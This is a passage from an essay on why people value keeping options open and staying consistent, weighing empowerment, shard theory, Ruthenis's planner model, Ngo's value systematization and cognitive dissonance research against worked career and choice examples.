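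Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the open grid. A box that the agent can't move lowers its empowerment nearby by getting in its way, while one that it can push raises its empowerment, because the agent can now control where the box ends up as well as where it stands. With five steps, empowerment rises from about 5.9 bits (61 possible results) to as much as 7.8 bits (about 220). But being able to push the box adds nothing if the agent can't see it.

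Nothing in the formula depends on whether the results are good. This makes empowerment very different from the value that the woman learned for the two villages:

| Number of options | Learned value if any option may be best | Learned value if one option always pays 0.9 and the others pay less | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.6 bits |

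An agent that seeks empowerment will pay to save the bad bakery if it can tell the two kinds of bread apart. So a built-in taste for empowerment could explain why people pay for useless options. But that taste alone would also make people reluctant to marry or specialise, and most people do both.

The measure also has technical problems. Someone has to decide how many steps ahead to look, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which the answer depends on whether that number is odd or even.

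### Two tests on people

Franziska Brändle and colleagues tested empowerment on people in *Empowerment Contributes to Exploration Behaviour in a Creative Video Game* (2023). They analysed the records of 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, an online game in which players start with four elements and combine them to make up to 720 objects. They found that players favoured combinations that seemed likely to work, but also ones likely to produce objects they could use to make many others. If players had cared only about making something new each time, they would have picked whichever combination seemed most likely to work.

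This preference disappeared in a version of the game without recognisable objects. Players had evidently been using what they knew about the world to guess which objects would be versatile. People can't act on a taste for options unless they have some idea which actions lead to more of them, so even an inborn taste for empowerment would depend on a learned world-model.

But the players may not have valued options for their own sake. The point of the game is to make new objects, and versatile objects help with that. If each new object is rewarding, its value will spread back to whatever made it possible, as the value of good bread spread back to the road. A better test would be to tell players that the game will end after their next move. Players who still tried to make the most versatile object would seem to value versatility itself, unless they were acting out of habit.

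In *Evidence for Surprise Minimization over Value Maximization in Choice Behavior* (2015), Philipp Schwartenbeck and colleagues tested the theory that people aim for valuable outcomes but also try to keep a wide range of outcomes possible. They measured this range by entropy, which is highest when there are many possible outcomes and all are equally likely. A model that included entropy explained people's choices between two options better than a model based only on the outcomes' value. People also sought entropy in a control task in which the outcomes had no explicit value.

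Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe this as keeping one's options open. But entropy measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, regardless of who or what decides between them. A raffle with ten equally likely prizes has high entropy, but the ticket holder has no control over which prize she gets, and so no empowerment. Someone might like raffles because she enjoys suspense. The result is therefore weaker evidence for a taste for freedom than "keeping one's options open" suggests.

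### Is empowerment nearly all that people want?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, gives empowerment a much larger role. He argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that it can explain most of what people value, including power, knowledge, status, curiosity and fun. His main exceptions are sexual attraction and the feelings that bind people to their families and allies. The essay mainly proposes that AI systems should aim to empower people, but it relies on this picture of human motivation.

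His argument begins with evolution. Natural selection favors traits that lead to reproduction, but a newborn is many years from reproducing, and no brain could plan that far ahead in detail. Selection would therefore favor giving the child a goal that it can pursue now and that will help with almost anything later. *Empowerment*, a companion to Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's other paper, had offered a similar hypothesis. Sugar lets a bacterium live longer and reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities, so one general drive might replace a long list of particular ones.

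Cannell also points to artificial agents that pursue only some version of empowerment. They move to the centres of rooms, escape from predators and learn to walk. This shows that such a drive could produce a lot of sensible behaviour, but not that people have it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain might produce human motives, disagreed with him in an online exchange. Byrnes gave three possible reasons why people do something empowering. They may have an inborn drive to do it, they may have learned from experience that it leads to good things, or they may have worked this out by reasoning or picked it up from other people. People who have never been in prison avoid it for the last reason.

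Byrnes suggested several ways to tell which explanation is right. If very young animals do something the first time they have the chance, as when baby mice run from the first bird they see, it must be inborn. If the benefit arrives years later, trial and error can't have taught the behavior. Distinctive involuntary reactions, such as laughter, also suggest an inborn drive. So does doing something even when it isn't empowering, although he allowed that people might have learned a simple rule and not its exceptions.

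The two argued mostly about play. Young animals play at fighting, which presumably makes them better at real fighting as adults. Cannell described a game in which his dog chases his cat and pins it down. He thought the cat runs away because it has learned that it can do little when pinned. Byrnes replied that this might explain why the cat runs once the chase has begun, but not why it joins in when it could be asleep. A kitten doesn't know that it will need to fight one day. He added that rats still play after researchers have removed their cortex, the part of the brain that does most of the learning Cannell had in mind.

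The underlying disagreement is about what an animal would have to know. Byrnes argued that an animal with a drive for empowerment will do what it has come to believe is empowering, and that belief may be wrong. Whether it helps to carry a lock-pick, for example, depends on whether you get locked out that afternoon or searched by the police. Newborn bats also flap their arms constantly and newborn humans don't, although flapping is equally useless to both at that age. Cannell answered that an animal only has to estimate its options from what it knows so far. Because a bat's arms suit flapping and a baby's suit flailing, the same general drive would make them practise different movements.

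Byrnes seems to have the stronger argument about play. A drive that rewards control over the next few seconds gives a comfortable kitten little reason to start a fight it may lose. Curiosity could explain the first few fights, but probably not months of them.

However, this doesn't show that the taste for open options is inborn. If evolution gave kittens a specific drive to play, they may have no general drive to increase their options. A young woman who keeps her savings in case she changes careers would then have to have one of Byrnes's other reasons, either that she has learned savings are useful or that someone told her they are. So the more often Byrnes is right to prefer specific drives, the more of the taste for options learning must explain.

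Cannell thinks that people learn a great deal, including which things give them control, but he assumes that the brain comes with a tendency to reward control. That tendency is added structure, so his position also differs from the idea that people learn to like options. In that account, the woman who learned to prefer the village with two bakeries needed only a reward for good bread.

### Telling the explanations apart

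An experiment with a small fee could separate these explanations. In each round, people would go either to a room with one key, which they have to press, or pay a penny to go to a room with two keys and press whichever they like. In one version, the second key would always pay less than the first and light a lamp of a different colour. In the other version, both keys would pay the same and light the same lamp. If people played enough rounds to get to know the keys well, the explanations would predict different behaviour:

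| Explanation | Second key always pays less | Both keys do the same thing |
|---|---|---|
| Learned value, correct for each room | Stop paying | Stop paying |
| Overgeneralised learned value | Stop paying, but more slowly | Stop paying, but more slowly |
| Bias in learning from free choices | Keep paying | Keep paying |
| Inborn taste for empowerment | Keep paying | Stop paying |

Supporters of empowerment would have to specify beforehand what counts as the same result. Klyubin and colleagues note that turning a page with the left hand has the same result as turning it with the right if the agent perceives only the page, but a different result if it also feels its hands. Someone who could feel which key she was pressing would have some empowerment even when both keys lit the same lamp. The researchers could reduce this problem by having people choose by pressing a single button early or late,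 though people can perceive that difference too.

The experiment should also include people who would pay to avoid the second key, like the minority in Freundt and colleagues' study who preferred to let a stranger choose. Reward learning can explain them fairly easily, because someone whose choices have often ended in regret or blame would learn to avoid choosing. If a taste for empowerment is inborn, it would have to be very weak in these people or outweighed by something else.

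## Does a planner that interprets its own habits explain more?

A trainee surgeon who wishes every Saturday that she were a violinist needs some way to keep to her plan while her medicine shard is weak. Ruthenis thinks a planner provides it. In his model, a person works out what her habits are for, combines the answers into a few general goals, and pursues those goals whatever her mood. This explains steady decisions better than shards alone do. It explains less well why people care about being steady, and Ruthenis later abandoned the part of the model that came closest to explaining that.

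### Changing overnight

Ruthenis first argued for a planner because people can change quickly. In his 2022 summary of shard theory, he pointed out that under the theory, old shards should have the most influence, so people should change slowly. But a good argument can change what someone does within a day. Ruthenis imagines a person who has long given money to local causes, eaten pork and believed in not killing. If someone proves to him that pigs are sentient, he may stop eating pork. If he becomes a utilitarian, believing he should do whatever produces the most welfare, he may stop giving to local causes. Yet a utilitarian shard would be far too new to outweigh a childhood habit. And in a police state, he could act as though he held whatever values the authorities demanded.

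Shard theory can explain two of these examples fairly well. Shards respond to what a person believes, so once he believes that pigs are sentient, the thought of pork can activate his old shard against killing. In the police state, his equally old wish to stay alive would be enough. The utilitarian is harder to explain, but he may be rare. In an online debate with Ruthenis about the model, one critic doubted that many people overhaul their motives after reading philosophy, and thought they mostly attach new justifications to their existing motives. Ruthenis agreed that most people are like this, but said that some make a point of acting on abstract conclusions. This limits what the argument can show, because plenty of people who want a steady career are not unusually philosophical.

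### Knowledge that a person can't state

*Value Formation* begins with an agent that has many habits and has only just acquired a planner. Ruthenis gave an example of such a habit when discussing the essay with Turner. A woman resting at night in an unfamiliar forest hears crunching nearby and is suddenly alert. Past reward built this reaction, because crunching at night sometimes means a predator. But the reaction contains no statement about predators, and she may not know why she is alarmed.

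The planner looks for actions that would reach a goal. Ruthenis defines a goal as something in the world-model together with the value that thing should have. The planner can use only what the world-model contains, so it can't directly use what the habits have learned.

For the same reason, learning would not simply give the planner the goal of getting reward. A planner that ignored the habits would lose much of what the agent had learned, and the agent would do worse at first. Ruthenis assumes that learning proceeds by small improvements, which rules out such a step. The agent may also lack a concept of reward, as people in the Stone Age had no concept of genes.

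Learning connects the planner to the habits. A habit can set the planner's task, as when pain makes someone think only about stopping the pain. It can interfere with the search for a plan, as when a frightened person flinches from considering certain options. It can also override the resulting plan, as when someone staggers back from a sudden danger. An agent at this stage would be as changeable as the woman who prefers music on Saturday and medicine on Monday.

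A planner becomes steadier by studying her own habits. She can notice when a habit becomes active, which other habits accompany it, and what happens when she follows it. She can also imagine a situation and see how she reacts, as philosophers do with thought experiments. The woman in the forest might conclude that her alarm at crunching sounds protects her from ambushes. She can then camp away from waterfalls so she can hear anything approaching, watch for movement in the grass, and teach all this to her child. The habit alone would not have led her to do any of this, because it responds only to crunching.

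Ruthenis suspects that people do this consciously. If so, researchers can partly check his model by asking people how they reached their decisions, which they can't do with bargains among shards that nobody is aware of.

### Turning many goals into few

Ruthenis calls the next step value compilation. When two goals both affect some third thing, the planner infers that they were for that thing and pursues it directly. His example is a vain man who grew up rich and loved expensive cars and silk pillows. On reflection, the man concludes that he values signs of high status. He still loves cars and pillows, but only as examples of such signs, and would happily exchange them for yachts and champagne.

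The merged goal is about as strong as the original goals put together, so if the man's love of cars had a strength of 3 and his love of pillows 2, his love of status would have a strength of about 5. The merged goal also replaces the originals, so if silk pillows stopped signalling status, he would stop seeking them out. Ruthenis adds that in people this takes time. A new shard grows around the merged goal, strengthened by the rewards that used to strengthen the old shards, which may then die out.

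Some goals have nothing to do with each other, such as a taste in fruit and an opinion about the Oxford comma, and the planner keeps both. Other goals conflict. Suppose a man wants to smoke and also wants to be healthy. If his wish for health is always stronger, the wish to smoke will eventually have no influence. But he can also ask what smoking does for him. If it helps him relax and makes him feel cool, he can treat these as two separate goals and look for something harmless that achieves both, such as the really good fidget toy Ruthenis suggests.

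People can use the same technique when their beliefs collapse. A woman who loses her faith can no longer serve God, but she may remember that she wanted a higher purpose and a community, and look for these elsewhere. A surgeon whose hands begin to shake could decide that she had wanted to heal people and do skilled work, and start training other surgeons. The model allows people to change course without becoming aimless. But it also makes inconsistency hard to detect, because almost any two careers have something in common, and someone who leaves medicine for banking can say that she wanted a challenge all along.

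### The same answer on Saturday and Monday

For someone choosing a career, a planner's main advantage is that it can take account of shards that are currently weak. Suppose again that the would-be surgeon's medicine shard gives 10 to a career in medicine, 9 to medicine with music at weekends, and 2 to a career in music, while her music shard gives the same options 2, 5 and 10. Each shard falls to a fifth of its strength in the other's setting, so if her shards alone decide, she prefers a career in music when she is at a rehearsal and a career in medicine when she is in the hospital.

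In Ruthenis's model, the planner weighs each shard by its average strength over the situations it expects. If she spends half her time in each setting, each shard averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 of its full strength. Medicine with music at weekends then scores 0.6 × (9 + 5) = 8.4.

| Plan | Half her time in each setting | Nine-tenths of her time in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A career in music | 7.2 | 4.6 |
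| A career in medicine | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Medicine, with music at weekends | 8.4 | 9.7 |

She gets the same answer on Saturday as on Monday, because the calculation depends on how she expects to spend her time, not on where she is when she makes it. If she expects to spend nine-tenths of her time in the hospital, medicine alone comes out slightly ahead, and in a demanding job she could gradually come to believe that she never cared much about music.

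However, a planner can work out the right plan and still not carry it out. Ruthenis and his critic disagreed about this in the case of a man who bets that he can sleep in a haunted house. The man never pictures spiders there, so his fear of them isn't triggered until he wakes up with one on his nose. Ruthenis thought that if the man had known "I avoid spiders" as an explicit goal, he would have checked the plan against it and turned down the bet. The critic replied that checking is not enough, because unless the man is still averse to spiders, he will notice that the plan involves them and go ahead anyway.

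The critic seems to be right. At a rehearsal, the would-be surgeon can know that medicine is the better plan and still need a motive to act on it. Ruthenis says that a shard forms around a merged goal once someone has lived with it for a while, and this shard could supply the motive. But he explains less about how a new resolution survives its first rehearsal.

### Spiders and the order of experience

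According to Ruthenis, people with the same habits can end up with different values if they discover those habits in a different order. He imagines a woman with three equally strong reactions to spiders: she likes looking at them, likes learning about their biology, and wants to flee when one is near. She lives where spiders are scarce, so she mostly looks at pictures and reads facts, and concludes that she likes spiders. Then she moves to a country full of them and is shocked to find that she is afraid.

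She may now decide that she likes spiders from a distance, or suppress the fear because it conflicts with what she believes about herself. If she had grown up with all three reactions, she might have concluded that spiders are interesting but unnerving. Her early conclusion matters because it went beyond her evidence. She had learned that she liked pictures of spiders and facts about them, but she concluded that she liked spiders in general, which would include the one on her pillow.

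People choose careers in much the same way. A student who has never met a patient may decide she wants to be a doctor because she enjoys biology lessons and hospital dramas. If Ruthenis is right, the student may later treat her dislike of hospitals as something to overcome, though she would have counted it against medicine if she had noticed it before deciding. This would explain some consistency in her decisions, but not a kind she should welcome.

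### Why merge goals at all?

Ruthenis argues that an agent whose habits take turns directing the planner would work against its own past and future efforts, and that others could exploit it. People seem to lose little through exploitation, as Arkes and colleagues found, but working against oneself can be harmful. For example, a woman who changes career every week will never qualify for one. But she can avoid this by resolving only the conflicts between her goals, so she has no reason to unify her tastes in fruit and punctuation.

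He also argues that running through a long list of separate goals is too slow, since someone might club you and take your food before you finish. But in that situation a quick reflex is better than any deliberate goal, however general.

His argument from unfamiliar situations is better. Someone who knows only the customs of a small community won't know how to act in a very different society, but someone who cares about giving others what they want can work it out. A first career is an unfamiliar situation too. Few people have enough careers to learn by trial and error, but they have made thousands of smaller choices. A planner that can infer what those choices were for can use the answer to choose a career.

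The suggestion that would best explain a wish for consistency is that learning builds the planner to look for unity. Habits taken together are a fairly good guide to reward, even though no single habit is reliable, so a learning process would do well to produce a planner that treats them as clues to a common purpose. Ruthenis relied on this argument more heavily in his discussion with Turner, where he said that shards have no tendency of their own to merge, but that learning builds the tendency to merge them into any sufficiently advanced mind. A person with this tendency might be bothered by contradictory goals even when they did her no harm. This is also the most speculative of his arguments, since it depends on what would be useful to a learning process and not on anything observed in people.

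### Why leave room to change?

Ruthenis gives two reasons why a person with a planner would also protect her ability to change. She has to infer what she wants, so she could be wrong about it. And she may have a shard that steers her toward staying changeable.

The uncertainty gives her a good reason to keep options open. In Kreps's theory of menus, the medical student didn't know her future tastes, but here she may be mistaken about her present ones. Suppose she is 80% sure that surgery suits her. If she is wrong, surgery is worth 2 to her and law is worth 7. Keeping the chance to study law is therefore worth 0.2 × (7 − 2) = 1. If she becomes 99% sure, it is worth only 0.05. People should therefore give up less to keep spare options as they get to know themselves, and someone who followed this policy would keep her options open in the steady way that Ruthenis described. Shin and Ariely's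 players did not follow it. They used up clicks to save rooms they knew were no better than the others.

A shard for changeability adds little to the case for a planner, because shard theorists could propose the same shard without a planner. It could have formed from past experiences in which having spare options proved useful.

### Does the planner take control?

Turner liked *Value Formation* but disagreed with much of it. In his comments on the essay, he said he saw no reason why shards should lose control to the planner. Ruthenis argues that learning gradually gives the planner more influence because it produces such good results. Turner thought the planner probably arises from shards that use it, and that they could go on using it however capable it became. Ruthenis accepted that the planner might well arise that way, but thought it would come to dominate wherever it started.

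The two also disagree about what values are. Turner holds that values direct a person's planning and are not a quantity that her planning tries to maximise. In his view, someone who values sweets has thousands of small tendencies, such as grabbing a sweet she sees, planning a trip to the shop when she is hungry, and salivating when she hears the word. If she lost the tendency to salivate, she would still value sweets. No part of her brain calculates a sweetness score for her planning to maximise. Turner also compares two pupils, one of whom cares slightly more about grades and the other slightly more about learning. Both reliably work hard at school, though neither has a precisely defined goal.

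Turner asked what value compilation would mean for an agent that likes diamonds and ice cream. Ruthenis answered that these can't be merged, so the agent would decide how much of one to give up for the other and look for the best total. He accepted that the agent might not want unlimited amounts, and might want only a thousand ice creams, for example. But he expected it to make sure it got and kept them.

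This narrows the disagreement about careers. A woman who always makes the same trade-off between medicine and music will be consistent over time, whether or not both serve one deeper goal. Turner's account can also explain her consistency, if the woman's shards are active enough when she plans.

Turner also doubted that people need a special drive to study their own habits. Someone who always stops at the doughnuts when she meant to walk straight out of the shop will learn to expect this the same way she learns to expect rain. Ruthenis objected that she could predict a habit without knowing what it was for. That is true, but prediction may be enough to keep her to her plan, because she can avoid the doughnuts by taking another aisle.

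Ruthenis replied to his other critic with a borrowed example. A woman who feels sick has to order a large cake for next week, and she places the order even though the thought of food disgusts her. Ruthenis took this as evidence that some part of the mind plans around later urges without having to feel them now. The writer who invented the example had suggested that she might instead imagine herself as a person with good foresight and find this attractive. A shard could motivate her in this way. That motive would also be closer to the drive for consistency than anything in the planner itself, because she would be acting on a wish to be someone who isn't ruled by how she feels at the moment.

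The same critic also asked why a planner that notices a pattern in its habits would adopt that pattern as a goal. A boy may notice that he tends to stay quiet and work hard at school without concluding that working hard is good. In the reply that used the cake example, Ruthenis admitted that he was not entirely sure how this happens. The gap is serious because his model depends on this step to turn habits into long-term aims.

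### Simpler values, and the opposite

Richard Ngo, another AI alignment researcher, described a similar process in *Value systematization* (2023). He defines it as learning to represent previous values as special cases of simpler, broader ones, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. For example, a child who likes winning games may grow into an adult who wants to achieve something on a large scale.

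Ngo thinks that people balance simplicity against conservatism, which means preserving their existing values and goals. Utilitarians give simplicity a lot of weight and adopt conclusions that others find hard to accept. Most people give it less weight, so they leave many conflicts unresolved. Inconsistency is easier to understand on this account than in a model where everything tends towards unity. Ngo also observes that people systematise their moral views far more than their tastes in food, which fits the fact that few people mind being inconsistent about what they eat.

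He also describes the opposite process, which he calls value concretization. Someone who wants a successful career may gradually come to care about particular ambitions, and someone who values friendship may come to care about particular friends.

This opposite process may matter more for keeping a career steady. The vain man could swap cars for yachts because he had merged his goals into a more general one. A doctor who has decided that she really values helping people can swap medicine for teaching or charity work just as easily. So value compilation should often make people more willing to change jobs, unless the cost of retraining stops them. But a doctor who has come to care about her own patients and operating theatre can't find those anywhere else.

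### Ruthenis revises his model

In his reply to Ngo's essay, Ruthenis said he had once held almost the same view but had moved away from it. His old model required a drive to unify values that was strong enough to overpower whole groups of particular values. He still found his account of how learning might produce such a drive plausible, but he thought it convoluted and no longer necessary.

His simpler explanation is that people think about the world at several levels of generality. A woman who likes Alice and Bob may have to think about a whole city. Planning for it is easier if she translates her liking into "I like people", which she stores for later use. Many particular values turn into one general value because there are fewer things to care about at the general level. An ideal agent would always remember that the general value was only a means to Alice's and Bob's happiness. But people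 never stop learning new values, so someone who often thinks about cities may come to care about people in general for their own sake.

Ngo thought this was part of the explanation, but that general ideas also change the particular values beneath them. Someone whose moral rules conflict may find that she never knew exactly what they required, and revise them to get clear answers. Another reader asked why she should revise them when she could follow whichever rule felt stronger at the time, as people often do. Ngo's answer depends on the person wanting simple or well-defined values, and Ruthenis doubted that people want this particularly strongly.

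The revised model explains quite well which decisions people are consistent about. A career is a general idea, and "medicine" stays the same while the shifts, patients and moods change. Someone who plans at that level will be steadier than someone who decides day by day, and people hardly ever plan small things like lunch that way. But in this version, her steadiness is a by-product of planning in general terms. The model doesn't explain why she would want to be steady or be bothered when she drifts. Ruthenis had claimed that shard theorists would have to copy his model to explain the drive for consistency, but his own later version doesn't clearly predict it either.

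A more recent essay, *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), casts doubt on whether people can extract values from their habits at all. It claims that human values are at present "diasystemic", meaning that each value is spread through the mind rather than contained in one piece of brain, one concept or one plan. For example, someone who meets an old friend again may feel a warmth that soon fades without bringing back their old way of being together. Similarly, a former surgeon could sincerely conclude that she values surgery, yet regain little of what once kept her at work. If the essay is right, a goal that someone can state is only a small part of what she values. This would also be a problem for shard theory, if that theory treats shards as separate units.

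### Do people learn to plan?

Ruthenis's summary of shard theory describes one way people could acquire a planner. The planner proposes a step, and the shards react to the consequences they expect. If they reject the step, the planner becomes less likely to propose it again. Eventually it produces acceptable plans straight away, without much negotiation. This is ordinary learning, except that the shards' approval takes the place of reward.

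*Value Formation* leaves open where in the mind the planner forms. It might develop from the mechanism that settles conflicts between habits, from a single habit, or from the world-model, perhaps the part that represents other people. Ruthenis's critic doubted that a separate planner exists. He compared planning to the way a language model writes, feeding each output back in as the next input. On this view, a person plans by letting one thought prompt another, and her shards influence every thought.

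The planner could be one compact procedure or a long chain of ordinary thoughts. The difference matters a good deal for AI, but much less for the drive for consistency. People could learn to plan in either case, so a planner is the kind of structure that can most easily be added to shard theory. Ruthenis says in a footnote that he still considers shard theory basically correct. An inborn urge to unify one's goals would be a bigger addition, but his revised model no longer needs one.

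### What would count against the model?

Ruthenis's model can explain almost any amount of inconsistency. Unrelated goals needn't merge, and habits can overrule the planner. Some habits can block reflection, for example by ruling out any line of thought that ends in hating one's friends. People also make mistakes about themselves, or adopt a ready-made ideology to avoid reflecting. And some decide to stop reflecting once they have a set of moral rules, and accept the contradictions. Each of these explanations is believable, but together they make the model very hard to refute.

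Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment is close to a fair test of whether people have an overpowering drive to unify their preferences, because it showed participants contradictions that they had time to think about and could easily fix. Participants left 37% of the contradictions unchanged. Some may not have understood the rules, but people with such a drive should have left fewer.

Experience doesn't always make values more unified, either. One reader of Ngo's essay pointed out that a beginner at chess learns a fixed value for each piece, while an expert judges each piece by its relation to the others and knows countless exceptions. If living well is a similar skill, people's values might become less uniform as their decisions get better.

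A better test could build on the example of the vain man. Researchers could find people who say they like some luxury, such as silk, only for its status, and convince them that it no longer has any. If these people have merged their goals, they should stop choosing the luxury once they have had time to think, even if they still reach for it by reflex. If they keep choosing it after careful thought, they probably liked the luxury itself and used status only to explain that liking.

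The spider example allows a sharper test, because it conflicts with simple reward learning. Suppose an unfamiliar activity is pleasant twice (a reward of 1 each time) and unpleasant once (−1). With a starting value of 0, a learning rate of 0.5 and no later rewards to consider, if the unpleasant experience comes last, the learned value ends at −0.125, and if it comes first, at 0.625. Simple reward learning gives the most weight to the latest experience. Ruthenis's model predicts that someone who has already concluded "I like this" will tend to explain a later unpleasant experience away.

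Under shard theory, we would expect people to protect an early liking by avoiding the unpleasant experience, so experimenters would have to control the order themselves. After the two pleasant experiences, they could ask half the participants to write down privately what they valued in the activity, and give the other half an unrelated task. If those who had interpreted their own reactions were no more forgiving of the unpleasant experience than the others, the result would count against Ruthenis's explanation of the woman who liked spiders.

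## Is the drive inborn, or learned from other people?

A planner could tell the would-be surgeon which career suits her best, but this alone would not make her care about sticking to it. People might be born with a motive to stick to their decisions, or they might learn it from others, who praise those who finish what they start. Psychologists have looked for an inborn motive mainly by studying cognitive dissonance. Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions clash, and change one or the other to relieve it.

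### Coming to like what one chose

In a 1956 experiment by Jack Brehm, women rated household appliances, chose one of two to keep, and then rated the appliances again. They rated the chosen appliance higher the second time and the rejected one lower. If careers work the same way, the young woman will like surgery a little more and music a little less simply because she chose surgery.

Researchers repeated this result for about fifty years before Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010) found a statistical flaw in the method. Suppose a woman really values a toaster at 6 and a coffee maker at 4, but each rating she gives is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. Experimenters want a difficult choice, so they pick two appliances she has rated equally. She can only have rated these two equally if she gave both a 5. She then chooses the toaster, which she has always preferred. When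 she rates them again, her ratings will average 6 and 4, so the gap grows from 0 to an average of 2 points even though her preferences never changed.

To address this problem, Chen and Risen added a control group that rates everything twice before choosing. The gap appears in this group too, where choosing can't have caused it. If the gap were 2 points in the control group and 2.5 points among people who chose after the first rating and before the second, the choice would account for only the extra half point. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, complained that researchers were still publishing studies that ignored the problem.

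However, Enisman and colleagues (2021) combined 43 studies with corrected designs and found that choosing still changed people's preferences, by about 0.4 standard deviations on average. Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to choose between holiday destinations and found that the choices still affected their ratings two and a half to three years later, but only if they had made the choices themselves.

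An effect of this kind would help people keep to their plans. But someone who comes to like surgery more because she chose it doesn't necessarily want to be consistent. She may stay because surgery now seems better to her, without realizing that her earlier choice is part of the reason.

### Values that shift before the decision

Festinger's theory implies that people change their preferences after a decision, to feel better about it. But *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations* (Lee and Holyoak, 2021) cites experiments in which people's evaluations began to shift before they committed to a choice. As someone leans towards one flat, for example, its good features start to seem more important and its bad ones less so.

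In the main experiment, 58 people rated 100 snacks for overall appeal, pleasure and nutrition, chose between 50 pairs of them, and then rated them again. Ratings of the chosen snacks rose relative to the rejected ones on all three measures. The shift was larger when the choice was harder, and when people had to give up more of one quality to get the other. For example, suppose one snack scores 90 for pleasure and 30 for nutrition, while another scores 20 and 80. If both qualities matter equally, the snacks are worth 60 and 50 overall. A snack that scores 65 and 55 and one that scores 45 and 55 have the same overall values as the first pair, but choosing the better one means giving up no nutrition.

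In four further experiments, the same pattern appeared when people did something other than choose, such as judging how similar two snacks were. Lee and Holyoak conclude that actively considering the options is enough to refine people's sense of how much each is worth. On this view, the pattern doesn't require an urge to be coherent. Once the young woman had thought hard about medicine and music, she would find it easier to tell which she valued more, and would have less reason to change her mind.

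This also complicates Chen and Risen's correction. People in the control group consider each option twice, so their ratings may shift partly because they have thought about the options. Subtracting the control group's shift could therefore remove some of the real effect along with the statistical illusion.

### When people argue against themselves

Dissonance theory's best-known prediction is that people who act against their own opinions for little reward will tend to change those opinions to match what they did. In 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a dull task had been fun. The students paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. Festinger argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, whereas students who had lied for $1 could feel better by deciding that they had enjoyed the task.

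Vaidis and colleagues (2024) tested a later version of this experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. Some were told they were free to refuse before writing an essay against their own opinion, and others were given little choice about writing one. A third group wrote a neutral essay. If people change their attitudes to justify what they freely did, those who felt free to refuse should have moved further towards the essay's position than those given little choice, but the two groups did not differ significantly.

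People who argued against their own opinion did end up closer to the essay's position than people who wrote the neutral essay, but they may have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments. So this large study gives little support to the idea that people are driven to bring their attitudes into line with their free actions. It doesn't contradict the experiments on choosing, because those involve giving up something attractive, not defending something one disbelieves. The essays were also short and had few consequences, so someone who has spent ten years training as a surgeon may feel a much stronger need to justify herself than the essay writers did.

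### Infants and monkeys

If choosing changes the preferences of infants and monkeys, the effect can't depend on stories that praise loyalty. Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007) tested four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. A monkey that seemed to like red and blue sweets equally might choose the red one, and then be offered a choice between the blue one and a green one. The monkeys tended to avoid the colour they had just turned down.

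Chen's objection applies here too. If the monkey slightly prefers red to blue, there are three possible rankings of the colours: red, blue, green; red, green, blue; and green, red, blue. In two of the three, it prefers green to blue. So if all three are equally likely, the monkey will reject blue again two times in three when offered blue or green, even if choosing has no effect on its preferences.

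The researchers therefore ran a second study (2010) in which children and monkeys chose between options they couldn't see. A blind choice can't reflect earlier preferences, yet both groups later tended to avoid what they had rejected. Silver and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect in 189 infants too young to talk, and ruled out a simple preference for new objects as the explanation.

These studies are fairly good evidence that the effect doesn't require language, an ideal of steadiness or a developed sense of self. They don't show that it is inborn, since even a one-year-old has had months to learn. They also don't show that infants want to be consistent. An infant may avoid a rejected toy only because turning away from it made it less interesting.

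### The animal that explains itself

People give reasons for their choices, including false ones, which infants and monkeys probably can't do. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (2020) describes an experiment in which participants tasted jams and picked their favourite. The experimenters secretly switched the jams and asked participants to explain their choice, and participants justified a jam they had not chosen. The paper suggests that people learn their own preferences much as they learn other people's, by observing behaviour and inferring the reasons for it.

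Yong, Li and Kanazawa (2021), in *Not So Much Rational but Rationalizing*, argue that this habit of explaining oneself evolved, and that it makes humans unique. In their view, people crave coherence even when it means believing something false, because being wrong can sometimes do less harm to a person's chances of survival and reproduction than being incoherent. Part of their case comes from the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who calls rationalisations useful fictions. When someone acts out of instinct, habit or custom, inventing a reason for the action can turn the information implicit in those influences into something she can use in later reasoning. This is close to what Ruthenis's planner does when it works out what a habit is for, but in Cushman's account the reason can be made up and still be useful.

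A craving for a coherent story would explain why drifting bothers people, since someone who leaves medicine after a bad week has to fit it into her account of herself. But the craving is also easy to satisfy. She could keep her promise to herself, or quit and decide that she had never really wanted to be a surgeon. Inventing a reason like this makes quitting easier to live with, so the craving is not the same as a drive for consistency over time.

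Yong and colleagues claim that only humans rationalise, but they call this speculative because researchers can't ask animals for their reasons. The monkeys' behaviour could be evidence against the claim, or it could have a simpler cause that doesn't involve reasons.

### Why other people reward consistency

Employers, patients and spouses all make plans that depend on what someone else will do, so they have an obvious reason to reward people for being predictable. Consistency can also be a sign of ability. Imagine that half of all doctors are skilled. A skilled doctor reads a scan correctly 90% of the time and an unskilled one 60% of the time, and there are only two possible diagnoses. A hospital manager who can't read scans shows the same one to a doctor twice, some months apart. If the two readings are independent, the probability that the doctor gives the same answer both times is

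skilled: 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

unskilled: 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

The manager should therefore raise her estimate of the chance that the doctor is skilled from 50% to about 61% if the answers match, and lower it to about 27% if they differ. She can do this without learning the right diagnosis.

Armin Falk and Florian Zimmermann proposed a model of this kind, in which people act consistently because consistency signals ability. They found in experiments that others do value consistency and that people anticipate this. But a doctor who remembers his first answer has a reason to repeat it even after he has noticed his mistake. If many doctors do so, the manager will no longer learn much from matching answers. Similarly, a trainee may stay in surgery because leaving would look like failing.

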